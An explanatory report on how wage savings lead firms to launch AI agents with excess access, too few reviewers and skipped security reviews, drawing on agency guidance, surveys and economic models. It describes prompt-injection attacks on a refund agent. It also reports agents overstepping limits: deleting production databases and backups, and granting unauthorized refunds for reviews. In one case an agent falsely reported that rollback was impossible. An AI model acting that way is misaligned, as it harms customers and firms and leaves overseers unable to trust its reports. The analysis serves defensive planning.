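# Labor-cost savings and security debt in AI agent deployments

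## What an AI agent can do in a firm, and what security debt means

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions in other systems, such as changing records or running code, as well as producing text. Firms use agents to answer customers, handle purchasing, install software updates and fix faults in their computer systems, partly to save on wages. For this work, an agent needs access to the firm's data and controls. The firm creates security weaknesses if it grants more access than the work needs, keeps too few people to check the results, or launches the agent before anyone has reviewed the security of the whole system. Software engineers call an accumulation of such weaknesses security debt.

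Fortune reported that Air Canada's chatbot told customers about a refund policy that did not exist. An AI agent that makes the same error can also pay the refund, which the chatbot could not do.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and cybersecurity agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes an agent as a large language model (the kind of AI model that generates text) combined with tools through which it acts, outside data sources, a memory, and a planning routine that links steps together. Designers intend such a system to run without continuous human intervention. The wage saving comes from this autonomy, which is also why an agent's permissions matter so much.

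Permissions are the data an agent can read and the actions it can take in a firm's systems. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) illustrates the idea with an airline, where a reservation clerk may make and cancel bookings, while a boarding clerk may also print a flight's passenger list. The airline might deliberately withhold the list from the reservation clerk so that a police request for it has to go to the right level of management. Under the paper's rule of least privilege, which follows the same thinking, every user and every program should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job" (quoted in Shostack + Friends Blog, *Star Wars and the Principle of Least Privilege*, 2005).

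### One refund, step by step

Suppose an online shop lets an agent handle refunds, and a customer writes that a $60 kettle arrived cracked. Security bodies recommend most of the controls in this example.

The agent starts by reading the message with a key to the support inbox. The key only needs to let it read tickets and send replies. No one has to approve this step, though a filter may hold back suspicious messages, and the log records the ticket number, the time and the text. Even this step is risky, because a stranger wrote the text and it goes into the model's input alongside the shop's own instructions.

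Next the agent uses a second credential to look up the account in the customer database. In a careful setup, this is a short-lived token that opens only the account attached to the ticket and expires when the ticket closes, while a careless setup uses a permanent password for the whole customer table, shared with the marketing software. The database can refuse any query that exceeds the token's permissions, and an administrator can revoke the token. The log records what was looked up and under which account name, so if several programs share an account, it doesn't show which one made the query. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners therefore want each agent to have its own identity and keys. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the reason in their glossary, where a principal is the entity that receives authorizations and therefore also "the unit of accountability in a computer system".

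Then the agent sends $60 back to the customer's card, using a key to the payment system. Any check that could stop the process should come here. The payment system can reject a refund larger than the original charge. The shop can require a supervisor's approval above some amount, say $100. Someone on duty can halt the agent. July guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) lists a way to interrupt or halt agents among the mechanisms firms should have. The joint guidance also makes designers or operators, never the agent, responsible for determining which actions need approval. The kettle refund is under the limit, so no person sees it before the money leaves.

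The payment log records the amount, the card and the time, but not the reason for the payment. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agent Security Starts with Scope Control* (2026) lists what an investigator needs to know to reconstruct the reason: what instruction triggered the action, how the agent interpreted it, what intermediate steps it took, and which systems and data it touched. It adds that in many firms this detail is incomplete or missing.

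Finally, the agent uses its write access to the order system to record the refund. A person is unlikely to check that entry beforehand, though an accountant may catch a mismatch later by comparing the order record with the payment log. The comparison works only if the agent cannot alter both, so the agencies tell firms to deny agents write access to logs and to require human approval before deleting any log.

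Four credentials, then, and only one step at which the shop had planned for a person to step in.

### Attacks, mistakes and exceeded scope

An attacker can put hostile instructions in text the agent reads. This attack, called prompt injection, is specific to systems built on language models. The kettle customer could add a line telling the agent to refund the last ten orders to a new card, or plant that line on a web page the agent opens while checking the claim. In the agencies' example, the text of a phishing email leads an email-monitoring agent to download malware. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that is tricked into using its privileges for someone who has fewer. Attackers can also use older methods, such as stealing the agent's key or taking over a third-party tool it relies on.

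An agent can also make mistakes without any attacker involved. *Invoice Enclosed* (2026), a post from CERIAS, a security research center at Purdue University, describes how a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live production database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. The agent then reported that rollback was impossible, but the user tried it and it worked. The post argues that no organization would give a first-week intern unsupervised write access to production and also let the intern certify the cleanup.

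The remaining case is an agent that exceeds its intended scope. The Cloud Security Alliance gives the example of a purchasing agent that should only suggest vendors but emails a supplier to ask for a quote. An action can exceed the scope the firm intended and still be within the permissions its systems grant. In a real case that came up in Australia in August 2026, an AI assistant booked gym classes further ahead than the rules permitted. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal, according to an ABC News report that the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discussed.

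A customer-service agent granted unauthorized refunds to get positive reviews, according to a CNBC article by Barbara Booth summarized in Virtuwise's *The Quiet Catastrophe*. *How to tackle agentic drift and build trust at scale* (Amla, 2026) describes what looks like the same agent. Both accounts are second-hand. Amla is also an executive at Kyndryl, which sells consulting services, so the case is more useful as an illustration than as evidence of how often this happens.

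These categories overlap in practice. The Replit deletion was a mistake, but it also violated a freeze that the agent had evidently been told to follow but that no permission enforced.

Excess access makes all of these failures worse because it increases the damage a misread message can do, though it has little effect on how often the model misreads one. If the refund agent's key works only for the order in the ticket, and only up to the price paid, a successful prompt injection gains the attacker at most $60 and a mistake costs the shop at most $60. An agent that over-grants refunds to get good reviews is held to the same limit, whatever its instructions. With an administrator's key to the payment system, none of those limits holds. The agencies write that lapses in managing privileges can turn the impact of a buggy agent "from minor to catastrophic".

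The joint guidance describes a scenario close to the shop's. A firm has an agent that sorts support tickets and retrieves account information. The firm adds a third-party scheduling component without thoroughly reviewing privileges, and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker compromises the component. The agent keeps relying on authorizations that the system checked once and stored, so the attacker can call sensitive account functions. Because the agent is poorly isolated from the firm's other agents, the attacker then moves on to those that handle billing and refunds. In another scenario, a malicious insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent's permissions allow both, so it does both, which destroys some of the evidence.

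Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, puts the point into a formula. Choi calls the bundle of data access, workflow reach and delegated action rights "authority exposure", and models the damage from a successful breach as

λ × α × a(θ)

where α is how widely the firm deploys AI, θ is how capable the AI is, a(θ) is the authority exposure that comes with that capability, and λ is how severe the loss is once someone has got in. If firms hand more capable systems more access, a(θ) rises with θ and each better model raises the stakes. If they apply least privilege, a(θ) can stay flat. Choi assumes the rising case for the sake of the model and does not claim that it holds for every AI system.

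Least privilege cannot prevent an agent from misusing the permissions its job requires. An agent that issues refunds, for example, can issue wrong ones, so a firm still needs people to check its work.

### From technical debt to security debt

The technical debt metaphor comes from Ward Cunningham's *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (1992), a report on a program for managing short-term securities. "Shipping first time code is like going into debt," he wrote. He wrote that a little debt speeds development if the team repays it promptly with a rewrite. Otherwise, every minute the team spends on the not-quite-right code counts as interest, and the debt can bring an entire engineering organization to a standstill. In the usual reading, which *Assessing Smart Contracts Security Technical Debts* (2021) sets out, the principal is the gap between the ideal decision and the actual one, and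 the interest is the additional effort it takes to pay the principal back.

In *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*, a 2009 video, Cunningham said that by debt he meant writing code that reflects a partial understanding of the problem, then reworking it as the understanding grows. He objected to a popular version of the idea, in which programmers write code poorly and plan to tidy it up later. A shop that gives its refund agent wide access for two weeks to learn which records the work requires, and then cuts the access down, would be borrowing in roughly Cunningham's sense. If the shop never cuts the access down, it resembles the credit-card holder he describes, whose whole income ends up going to interest.

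Even the two weeks carry a risk that Cunningham's programmers did not face, because an attacker may turn up in the first week. In *Security Debt*, a review of 22 publications, Martinez, Quintano and colleagues (2021) made this the main difference between security debt, where the interest is added risk, and technical debt, where it is added work. They concluded that a team incurs security debt when it applies limited solutions, intentionally or not, to reach the security a system needs in operation. *Security Debt in Practice* (Boufaied, Ghaleb and Masood, 2025), based on interviews with 22 software practitioners in ten countries, likewise separates willful debt, where a team trades security for faster delivery, from unintentional debt, which comes from poor awareness or training.

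Security debt is still "not a well-defined concept", according to *Vulnerability Patching Across Software Products and Software Components* (2025), a study of the software company Red Hat. Industry has settled on a measurable definition. Veracode's *2026 State of Software Security* (2026) defines security debt as known vulnerabilities that have stayed unresolved for more than a year, and reports that 82% of organizations and 49% of applications have some. Veracode sells tools for repairing such flaws, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but its data are extensive and come from scans and penetration tests of 1.6 million applications.

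The measure excludes flaws that nobody has found, flaws less than a year old, and nearly everything that is not a flaw in code. These omissions matter a good deal for agents. A refund agent could pass a code scan with no findings even if it had a master key to the payment system, kept no record of the reasons for its payments, and had nobody checking a sample of its decisions.

A broader definition suits agents better. It treats security debt as the stock of security weaknesses that a firm has left unfixed, knowingly or not, and will have to repair or pay for later. This includes excess permissions, missing logs and absent reviewers. The literature already leans this way. Martinez and colleagues list missing security requirements, faulty configuration and inadequate testing among the sources of debt, *A Taxonomy for Understanding the Security Technical Debts in Blockchain Based Systems* (2019)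 includes ignored security standards, and ISACA's *Security Debt Is Eating Your Organization Alive* counts shared passwords that nobody ever changed. Absent reviewers stretch the term furthest, since their absence is not a defect in any system. Still, somebody will have to fill the gap, and until then the other weaknesses are harder to notice. A drawback of the broader definition is that it loses the countability of Veracode's, because a scan can't detect a missing reviewer.

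The comparison with a loan is also inexact. Unlike a borrower, who knows the balance, a firm does not know how many weaknesses it has or what any one of them would cost, so the debt can grow unnoticed. There is also no repayment schedule. Martinez and colleagues point out that the interest falls due mainly when someone exploits the weakness. If nobody discovers it, the firm pays nothing, which makes neglect look like good management for long periods. Partial repayment is less dependable too. Paying off half a loan halves the interest, but closing half the ways into a payment system may leave an attacker with all the access the attack requires.

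Security debt differs from an ordinary loan in who the creditor is. The creditor may be an attacker, who lent nothing and collects anyway, or a customer, who trusted the shop to protect an address and card number and can suffer the loss without having agreed to the risk.

The wage saving, meaning the pay and related costs a firm stops bearing when an agent takes over the work, begins only when the agent goes live, so each month of delay forgoes a month of savings. Before launch, the firm has to decide how much access to give the agent, how many people to keep on to check it, and how much of the security review to finish. The quick or cheap choice in each case tends to leave a weakness, such as a credential that opens too many systems, a log nobody reads, or an attack nobody tested. These weaknesses can accumulate as the firm adds agents, until one of them causes a loss for the firm or its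 customers. This is an argument about incentives, and any step in it could turn out to be weak. Few sources directly measure the connection between saved wages and poor security, so each step needs its own evidence.

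## How savings on wages bring the launch date forward

The business case for an agent that takes over a team's work fits on one line:

net saving = wages avoided − agent costs − oversight staff

Wages avoided are the wages the deployment saves, and agent costs are the software, its computing power and upkeep. Oversight staff are the people who stay on to approve, sample, monitor or correct the agent's work. The delay cost is one month's net saving for each month the launch is postponed.

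The formula includes oversight staff only as an expense and omits breaches, so a firm that planned by it alone would keep no reviewers. To account for security, the firm has to add a separate estimate of how likely a breach is and what it would cost. This estimate is much less certain than a payroll figure.

### A hypothetical launch

For example, a firm might spend $6.0 million a year on a team of 100 people. An agent that can do their work would cost $1.2 million a year, and the firm would keep ten reviewers for $0.9 million. The net saving would be $3.9 million a year, or $325,000 a month.

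The firm's security staff ask for three months before launch to review the agent's access, likely attacks, logging and recovery. The work would cost $100,000 and the delay $975,000. The review would cut the yearly chance of a $10 million breach from 6% to 2% for three years, preventing $400,000 of expected loss a year, or $1.2 million in total. But the firm would bear only 60% of the loss from a breach, with customers and other outsiders bearing the rest. It would therefore spend $1,075,000 to save itself $720,000, so it launches without the review.

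If the firm counted everyone's loss, it would compare the full $1.2 million with the same cost and do the review, though the margin would be only $125,000.

Suppose instead that the agent only assists the team, so nobody leaves, and faster work saves the firm $1 million a year. A three-month delay then costs $250,000 in lost savings, which brings the total cost of the review to $350,000. The firm will pay that to avoid an expected loss of $720,000.

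| | Agent replaces the team | Agent assists the team |
|---|---|---|
| Net saving per year | $3,900,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Cost of three months' delay | $975,000 | $250,000 |
| Cost of the review work | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Total cost of reviewing before launch | $1,075,000 | $350,000 |
| Expected loss avoided, firm's share | $720,000 | $720,000 |
| Expected loss avoided, everyone's | $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 |
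| Firm's choice | Launch without review | Review first |

The breach risk is the same in both columns, an assumption that favors the argument. An assisting agent would probably be less dangerous because people see its work before it takes effect, so a review of the agent would be worth less. But even if the review were worth half as much to the firm, $360,000, it would just cover its cost.

With these risks, the firm reviews out of self-interest if its net saving is below about $2.5 million a year and skips the review if the saving is higher. Above about $4.4 million, the review would cost more than it saved even if the firm bore the whole loss, so on this arithmetic a large enough wage saving makes skipping it defensible and not merely selfish. The firm in the example falls between the two figures, so it skips a review that would be worth doing once everyone's losses are counted.

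Delay accounts for nine-tenths of the cost of the review. The firm would still skip the review if the work were free, but would do it if it took less than about 1.9 months.

The firm could also launch now and do the review during the agent's first three months. It would lose no savings, but it would run the higher risk for those months, at an expected cost to itself of $60,000, and pay $100,000 for the review. On these numbers, that is better than either reviewing first or never reviewing, even counting losses to others. It is close to what Cunningham had in mind when he defended taking on a little debt and repaying it promptly. It depends on the firm actually doing the review after launch, and on a review of a running system costing no more and being as thorough as one done beforehand. The firm can't safely assume either once other systems rely on the agent.

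A real firm would know its payroll exactly but would have to guess the 6% and the 2%. Its estimate of the saving would also be partly a guess. CERIAS cites a June survey by the consultancy Bain in which the double-digit cost reductions that firms expected from AI mostly did not happen, and a PwC survey in which 56% of chief executives said AI had neither raised revenue nor cut costs over the past year. If the firm in the example saved $2 million a year instead of $3.9 million, the review would have cost it $600,000 and been worth doing. An inflated forecast can therefore lead a firm to skip a review that would have benefited it.

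The forecast can easily leave out the cost of making the cuts. HP expects to spend about $650 million on restructuring to reach yearly savings of about $1 billion, according to CFO Dive. The forecast can also leave out the cost of usage. AI providers usually charge by the token, a small chunk of text, and CERIAS reports that Uber used up its 2026 budget for AI coding in four months. In the example, though, the agent's bill would have to more than double, to about $2.6 million, before the firm preferred the review. The effect on the employees who remain is less visible. In an August article in Fortune (2026), one of the researchers on a study of job reviews, company finances and layoff announcements argues that layoffs made in the name of AI worsen employees' attitudes toward it. The researchers found that those attitudes were among the strongest predictors of productivity at firms that use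 AI, and concluded that the layoffs cancel out the expected gain.

### How the date becomes hard to move

At this stage, the firm can still recheck its numbers and postpone the launch. That becomes harder once it has budgeted for the savings, announced the layoffs or set targets for AI use.

Budgets are the most ordinary source of pressure to launch early. Accounting Today's *CFOs plan to cut jobs, overhead with AI* describes a Gartner survey in which finance chiefs were setting explicit targets for savings on operating expenses. Of those surveyed, 54% expected overhead to grow between one and five percentage points more slowly than revenue. In November 2025, HP announced that it would cut 4,000 to 6,000 jobs by the end of its 2028 fiscal year as part of a program to adopt AI. A three-month delay on one project would hardly affect a plan that long, but in a department with a one-year target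 it would remove a quarter of the year's saving, and a manager would have to explain the gap.

In an Economist Impact study reported by CFO Dive, 42% of finance chiefs saw headcount reduction as the clearest way to get a return on AI spending, while 43% disagreed, calling it a narrow and potentially short-sighted measure.

A firm that announces a layoff commits itself publicly. In October 2026 American Express said it would cut 5% of its workforce, which Canadian HR Reporter covered under the headline *Amex to cut 5 per cent of workforce 'to prepare for AI'* (2026). The company's third-quarter profit had just beaten analysts' expectations, so it was not cutting jobs because of a bad quarter.

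Once the staff have left, the delay cost in the formula disappears because the firm has already stopped paying their wages. But the firm now has more work than its remaining staff can do, which is a stronger reason to switch the agent on than a forgone saving. It has also lost the simplest fallback, which is to let the old team carry on until the review is finished.

"Many CEOs turn to layoffs to demonstrate quick AI returns," said Helen Poitevin, an analyst at Gartner (2026). The firm surveyed 350 executives at companies that had revenue of at least $1 billion and were piloting or using AI agents or other automation. About 80% reported workforce reductions, and the rate was nearly the same at companies with higher returns as at those with modest or negative ones. If companies had cut jobs only where the technology had worked, the two groups should have differed. The survey is weaker evidence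 on timing, because the published results do not show whether the cuts came before or after the technology worked.

Usage targets also encourage earlier launches, though less directly. According to press reports collected by CERIAS, Accenture told senior employees that they risked missing promotions if they did not use AI, and Meta encouraged use with internal leaderboards. Meta's staff used 73.7 trillion tokens in about thirty days. Both companies have since tried to limit consumption. CERIAS explains the reversal by Campbell's Law, the observation that the more weight a number carries in decisions, the more it distorts the activity it is meant to measure. A manager judged on AI use gets no credit for an agent until it is running, so time spent waiting for a security review counts for nothing. These targets covered employees' use of AI tools, however, not the launch of agents, so their effect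 on launch dates is an inference.

In these cases, firms set the savings, staffing or level of use in advance. None of the cases documents a firm that dropped a security review to meet a launch date, so the conclusion that firms then cut the review is an inference from the arithmetic.

### Cutting jobs before the agent can do the work

A firm that cuts jobs in anticipation of AI has to decide how many people it can spare before it knows what the agent will do well. Orgvue's *New research exposes the complexity of deploying AI systems in the workforce* (2026) reports a September 2025 survey of 300 US human-resources managers. Of the companies that had made layoffs, 23% said they had relied on general assumptions about what AI can do, not on an analysis of specific roles. Orgvue sells workforce-planning software, so it gains if firms conclude that they planned badly. Still, some of the same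 companies later rehired, which is hard to explain if they had understood the work.

Firms also act in anticipation of AI by leaving jobs unfilled. Forrester's *Is AI Coming For Your Team Next?* reports that 58% of business leaders in the firm's 2025 survey had slowed hiring until they knew more about how AI would affect their operations. Slowing hiring is more cautious than a layoff and easier to reverse, but a team that has shrunk through a year of unfilled vacancies also has fewer people to do the work during a review.

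Firms made many of these decisions early in their use of AI. According to research by the consultancy Oliver Wyman, cited by Tom's Hardware, 67% of companies were still mainly planning or piloting AI, and 53% of chief executives thought it was too early to judge the return, up from 41% a year earlier.

The number of jobs involved is uncertain. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That averages about 5,000 a month. The count covers only announced cuts, so it leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. It also includes any layoffs that companies attributed to AI for the sake of appearances. It does not separate jobs that an agent had already taken over from jobs the company expected one to take over later.

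The monthly figures from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks layoff announcements, vary too widely to reflect changes in the technology. Employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 announced cuts in May 2026 and for 1,265 in October. AI systems did not get worse over the summer, so either employers changed the reason they gave or they timed the cuts for other reasons.

Goldman has evidence for the second explanation. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that its economist Joseph Briggs found companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. A firm driven mainly by the $325,000 it loses with each month of delay would not wait for a recession. The cost of delay is evidently only one of the things that set the launch date, and in good years it may not be the main one. If the pattern holds for agents, launches could cluster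 in downturns, when firms are also short of money for reviews, but that is speculation.

### Why competitors automate more than is good for them

Rivals can add to the pressure. In Orgvue's *Human-first, machine enhanced* (2026), 57% of organizations said they had deployed AI because their competitors had. Many felt pressure to deploy quickly, and Orgvue blames that pressure for the projects that failed (35%) or remained in pilot (43%). The survey can't firmly establish the cause, since projects also fail for many other reasons.

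*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models how competition could lead firms to replace more workers than is profitable for them as a group. In the model, workers are also customers. When a firm lays people off, they spend less, and every firm that sells to them loses revenue.

The model has N identical firms. Each decides what fraction of its tasks to hand from people to AI, and saves s on every task it hands over, where s is the wage minus the cost of the AI. The easiest tasks go first, so each further one is harder to integrate, and the parameter k sets how quickly that difficulty rises. Each automated task also removes an amount d from the demand for the whole industry's products:

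d = wage × share of income that workers spend in the industry × share of lost pay they do not recover

The firms divide the industry's revenue equally. A firm that automates a task therefore keeps all of s but loses only d/N in sales, while its rivals lose the rest. It goes on automating until the next task is no longer worth it to the firm itself, which happens at the fraction

(s − d/N) / k

If the firms could decide together, they would count the whole of d and stop earlier, at

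(s − d) / k

In the paper's illustration of this gap, the wage is 1 and AI costs 0.30, so s is 0.70. Workers spend half their income in the industry and recover 30% of their lost pay, so d is 0.35. With seven firms and k equal to 1, each firm automates 65% of its tasks, although 35% would bring the group the most profit. Each firm gains about 6.1% of its original wage bill if all seven stop at 35%, but only 1.6% if they all go to 65%.

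A single firm can't protect itself by holding back. If it stops at 35% while the other six go to 65%, it ends up 2.9% of its wage bill worse off than before anyone automated, because it loses the same customers and saves less money. If it goes to 65% while the other six hold back, it gains 10.6%. Automating further is more profitable whatever the rivals do, so the firms can foresee the outcome and still end up there. A promise of restraint would not hold, since each firm would profit from breaking it.

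The gap grows with the number of competitors. A monopolist bears all the lost demand, so it has no gap. With these parameters, firms in a market with very many competitors automate at twice the jointly profitable rate. Better AI widens the gap when it raises output as well as cutting costs, because each firm then hopes to take sales from the others, and those gains cancel out when they all do it. Retraining and profit-sharing narrow the gap, but the only instrument in the paper that closes it is a tax on each automated task equal to the loss that task causes rivals.

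The harm in this model is lost consumer demand, and the model does not include security breaches, permissions or reviews. It also has no launch date, because all the firms choose once, at the same time. The harm is a theoretical prediction rather than a measurement. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas write that displacement has not yet reached the scale and speed at which the effect should show up in profits, and that the effect may stay too small to detect if new jobs keep pace.

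The incentive is similar for security, because in both cases the firm keeps the whole saving and bears only part of the harm. Lost demand harms rival firms, so it would not distort a monopolist's decision, but a breach can harm customers, and a monopolist has customers too. Competition could still affect security if a rival that launches first can cut its prices and win business, because each month of delay would then cost the firm more than the $325,000 in the example. The model does not show this, but it is a plausible extension.

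### When the agent assists, or when AI is only the label

This applies to firms that use agents to replace people, and many firms say they don't. In Forrester's 2025 survey, 75% of business leaders agreed that AI is not a replacement for employees, and 80% expected it mostly to augment people's abilities. TechRadar's *AI might not actually be killing off jobs like we thought* reports a Gartner survey in which only 15% of respondents were considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous agents, compared with about 75% for agents of any kind. Such firms are closer to the right-hand column of the table, where the review pays for itself and the wage saving gives no reason to skip it.

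This reply is strong, but the surveys behind it are getting old. Gartner has since forecast that spending on agent software would rise from $86.4 billion in 2025 to $206.5 billion in 2026, and firms that had no use for autonomous agents in 2025 may have changed their minds. The two uses also overlap. If an assistant lets 60 people do the work of 100 and the firm lays off the other 40, the remaining staff still check the assistant's work, but most of the saving comes from wages.

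A more skeptical view is that employers often use "AI" as a respectable name for ordinary cost cutting, which critics call AI washing. A February article in Fortune (2026) judged that cuts of 1,700 jobs at the chip-equipment maker ASML and 14,000 at Amazon came from trimming bloat and not directly from automation. Orgvue found that 43% of organizations gave economic conditions as the main reason for their redundancies and 31% gave restructuring, while 69% of HR leaders said that AI was being used to justify a broader range of changes. When Gallup asked laid-off Americans in early 2026 to describe in their own words why they had lost their jobs, 1% gave AI as the primary cause. That figure could be too low, because workers may not know why their employer chose them, but it would have to be far too low for AI to be a leading cause of layoffs.

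If a firm would have made the cuts anyway, its wage saving does not depend on the agent, and it loses none of that saving by postponing the launch. The example does not describe that firm, but attributing the cuts to AI can still put it under pressure to launch. Lichtenberg reports that Andy Challenger, whose firm tracks the announcements, argues that AI is replacing "the money for those roles," whether or not it is replacing individual jobs. A firm that has moved the salaries into its AI budget and told investors that AI will cover the work needs an agent that appears to be doing it.

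## Why agents are given more access than the work needs

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell firms in joint guidance never to give an agent "broad or unrestricted access", especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Many firms come close to doing so anyway, mostly for mundane reasons. Working out before launch what an agent should be able to read and do can take skilled people days, while granting too much access takes minutes and causes no visible problem at the time.

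### How a firm grants access

To give the online shop's refund agent only the access it needs, someone first has to list the refund team's tasks, including awkward ones such as refunding a customer who paid partly with a gift card. The best person to write this list is usually a member of the team, possibly one whose job the agent is about to take. It is quicker to copy an employee's access rights instead, since they were evidently enough to do the job.

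Giving an agent access to a whole application is much quicker than limiting it to what the work needs. To limit access, an engineer has to work out which records the agent must read and which actions it must take for each task. Refunding a cracked kettle, for example, requires reading one order record and refunding one payment. The payment system may not offer a permission that narrow. If it offers only a read-only key and a full-access key, the engineer has to build a small program that sits between the agent and the payment system and passes on only valid refunds.

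The agent also needs its own account, which no person or other program uses. Creating the account is easy, but connecting it to every system the agent works in can be hard, so teams reuse a shared account or an employee's login that already works.

The next step is to set limits and expiry dates, such as $100 per refund, perhaps $5,000 a day in total, and a token that stops working when the ticket closes. Expiring tokens require software to issue new ones and someone to repair it when it fails, so a permanent key with no cap is easier to maintain.

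The team then tests the agent on old tickets and adjusts its access. A missing permission causes an immediate error, so someone notices and fixes it, but the team finds an unnecessary permission only by looking, for example by checking that the agent can't refund more than the customer paid. Under time pressure, the easiest way to stop the errors is to keep adding broad permissions, and nobody has an equally pressing reason to remove them afterwards. If the agent keeps pausing to ask for approval, the team can also switch off the prompts.

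*Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports on a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Aembit, which sells access-management software, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Asked how long it takes to set up and maintain credentials for a typical agent, 17% of respondents said less than a day, 23% said one to three days, 20% said four to ten days, 7% said longer, and 32% did not know. The question did not cover listing the tasks or testing the limits. Baron suggests that when the work takes several days, shared accounts, inherited permissions and long-lived credentials may become "pragmatic shortcuts". That is plausible, but it is Baron's interpretation, not a reason respondents gave.

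The delay is probably a bigger obstacle than the engineer's pay. The hypothetical firm that loses $325,000 with each month of delay would lose about $150,000 over ten working days, while the engineer might cost $10,000. If the firm started the access work early enough to avoid the delay, it would pay only the $10,000.

A company might not have an engineer to spare for limiting an agent's access. In a survey of 306 security executives completed in June, 39% named budget and headcount limits as a barrier to securing AI, according to *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) from Okta, which sells identity management software. More of them, 48%, named a lack of visibility into AI identities, so understaffing is at most part of the explanation.

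### Why taking over a job requires wider access

An agent that assists a refund clerk needs very little access. It reads the ticket, finds the order and drafts a reply, and the clerk issues the refund using their own permissions. An agent that replaces the clerk has to issue the refund itself and do everything else the clerk did, including tasks that come up twice a year. It needs access for all of those tasks, though any one ticket requires only a small part of that access.

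Every permission the firm withholds leaves some work for a person. Suppose 95% of the work in the hypothetical firm needs only a few narrow permissions, while the other 5% needs the right to merge accounts, change bank details and override prices. If people keep doing that 5%, at the same cost per task as before, the firm gives up about $300,000 of the $6 million a year it hoped to save in wages. It can recover that money by granting the agent the most dangerous permissions in the department, for tasks the agent will rarely do.

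Copying an employee's access rights to an agent is riskier than the employee's years without incident can make it seem. Employees collect rights as they change roles and cover for colleagues, and they leave most of these rights unused. A refund clerk who could technically export the whole customer table has no reason to, may not know how, works eight hours a day, and would have to explain the export to a manager. These informal restraints don't apply to an agent, which acts on text that strangers write, runs all night, and can make thousands of requests before anyone reads the log. There is less risk that an agent will misuse its access out of resentment toward the employer, but an attacker who takes control of it might do so.

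An agent may also use rights that nobody meant to give it. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) describes how an AI agent deleted a production database using a long-lived token it had found on a developer's machine. The token gave access to the whole account. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Jer Crane, whose company makes software for car-rental firms, identified the agent as the coding tool Cursor, running the model Claude Opus 4.6, and said that it had also deleted the backups.

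Railway, which hosted the database, already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion made on its website. Mahmoud Abdelwahab explained on the company's blog that its API deleted the data at once, as it would have for any automated script. Railway recovered the database and extended the 48-hour window to API deletions. It also planned to reassess how finely customers can restrict a token, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*.

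### How common excess access is

In Baron's survey, 74% of respondents agreed that agents often receive more access than their tasks require (53% "somewhat" and 21% "strongly"). Respondents were giving an opinion about agents in general, so the 74% is not the share of firms that had examined their own agents and found excess access.

The answers about practice are more informative. Respondents could choose several answers, and 43% said their agents used shared accounts, 36% said agents had dedicated identities, and 31% said agents operated under an employee's identity. 52% said agents at least sometimes inherited access meant for a person or another system. Only 18% said an agent's access typically depended on its own permissions, while 23% said it followed the permissions of whoever made the request. Following the requester's permissions can be sensible for an assistant, because the agent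 can then do no more than its user. It doesn't work for the refund agent, whose requests come from customers.

SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) reports on a survey by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates for Cequence, which sells security for agents and APIs. The survey covered 202 IT and security leaders at organizations with at least 1,000 employees. While 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, only 33% said they gave agents least-privilege access scoped to the task. At least 61% were therefore confident without reporting that they limited access in this way.

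The remaining answers in the EMA survey show what firms do instead:

- 38% grant broad standing access and review it periodically.
- 8% grant broad access and rarely or never review it.
- Nearly 11% give the agent all the permissions of whoever deployed it.
- Almost 9% have no consistent process.

Some of the 38% may be right that their agents need broad access. Randolph Barr, Cequence's security chief, thinks the confidence usually reflects compliance, because everyone assumes the result is secure if the firm has a policy and people follow the workflow. The person responsible for security often doesn't make the decision. Chief information or technology officers approved 55% of deployments in the survey, while security chiefs had that authority in 16% of organizations.

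Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), an earlier survey with 445 responses from September and November 2025, measured what agents did rather than what access they held. Zenity, which sells security for agents, paid for the survey and helped write it. Agents exceeded their intended permissions "occasionally or sometimes" at 53% of organizations and never at 8%. Zenity's chief executive described such violations as routine for nine in ten organizations, but that figure counts every answer except "never" as routine.

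In the EMA survey, 65% of organizations had seen an agent act outside its intended scope, including 29% that suffered measurable harm and 36% that caught the action in time. These violations are indirect evidence of excess access, because systems that enforced what the firm intended would have blocked them. However, permissions can't express every intention, as with the purchasing agent that emails a supplier for a quote.

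Survey figures for shared credentials range from 3% in EMA's report to 43% in Baron's, with Okta's at 21%. Okta's category also includes service accounts with broad permissions. Differences in the questions probably explain much of the gap, but it is still a good reason not to rely on any one of these percentages.

IBM's figures cover only organizations that have had a breach. IBM's *13% of organizations reported breaches of AI models or applications* (2025) reports that 97% of that 13% had no AI access controls in place. IBM's *AI-powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) summarizes the next edition of the study, which covered 602 organizations with data breaches. About one in five reported a breach involving AI, and 92% of those lacked proper AI access controls.

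Neither percentage means much without knowing how many other firms lacked the controls. In 2026, only 40% of organizations in the study used access controls on AI models and data, so going without was common even where no AI system had been breached. If both questions measured the same thing, roughly 31% of the organizations without controls had an AI-related breach, compared with about 4% of those with them. That is a large difference, but firms with access controls probably take other precautions too, and a breach may lead a firm to decide that its controls were not "proper". IBM's figures also cover attacks on AI models and applications of all kinds, so they are weak evidence of how much access agents have.

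### The Replit deletion of July 2025

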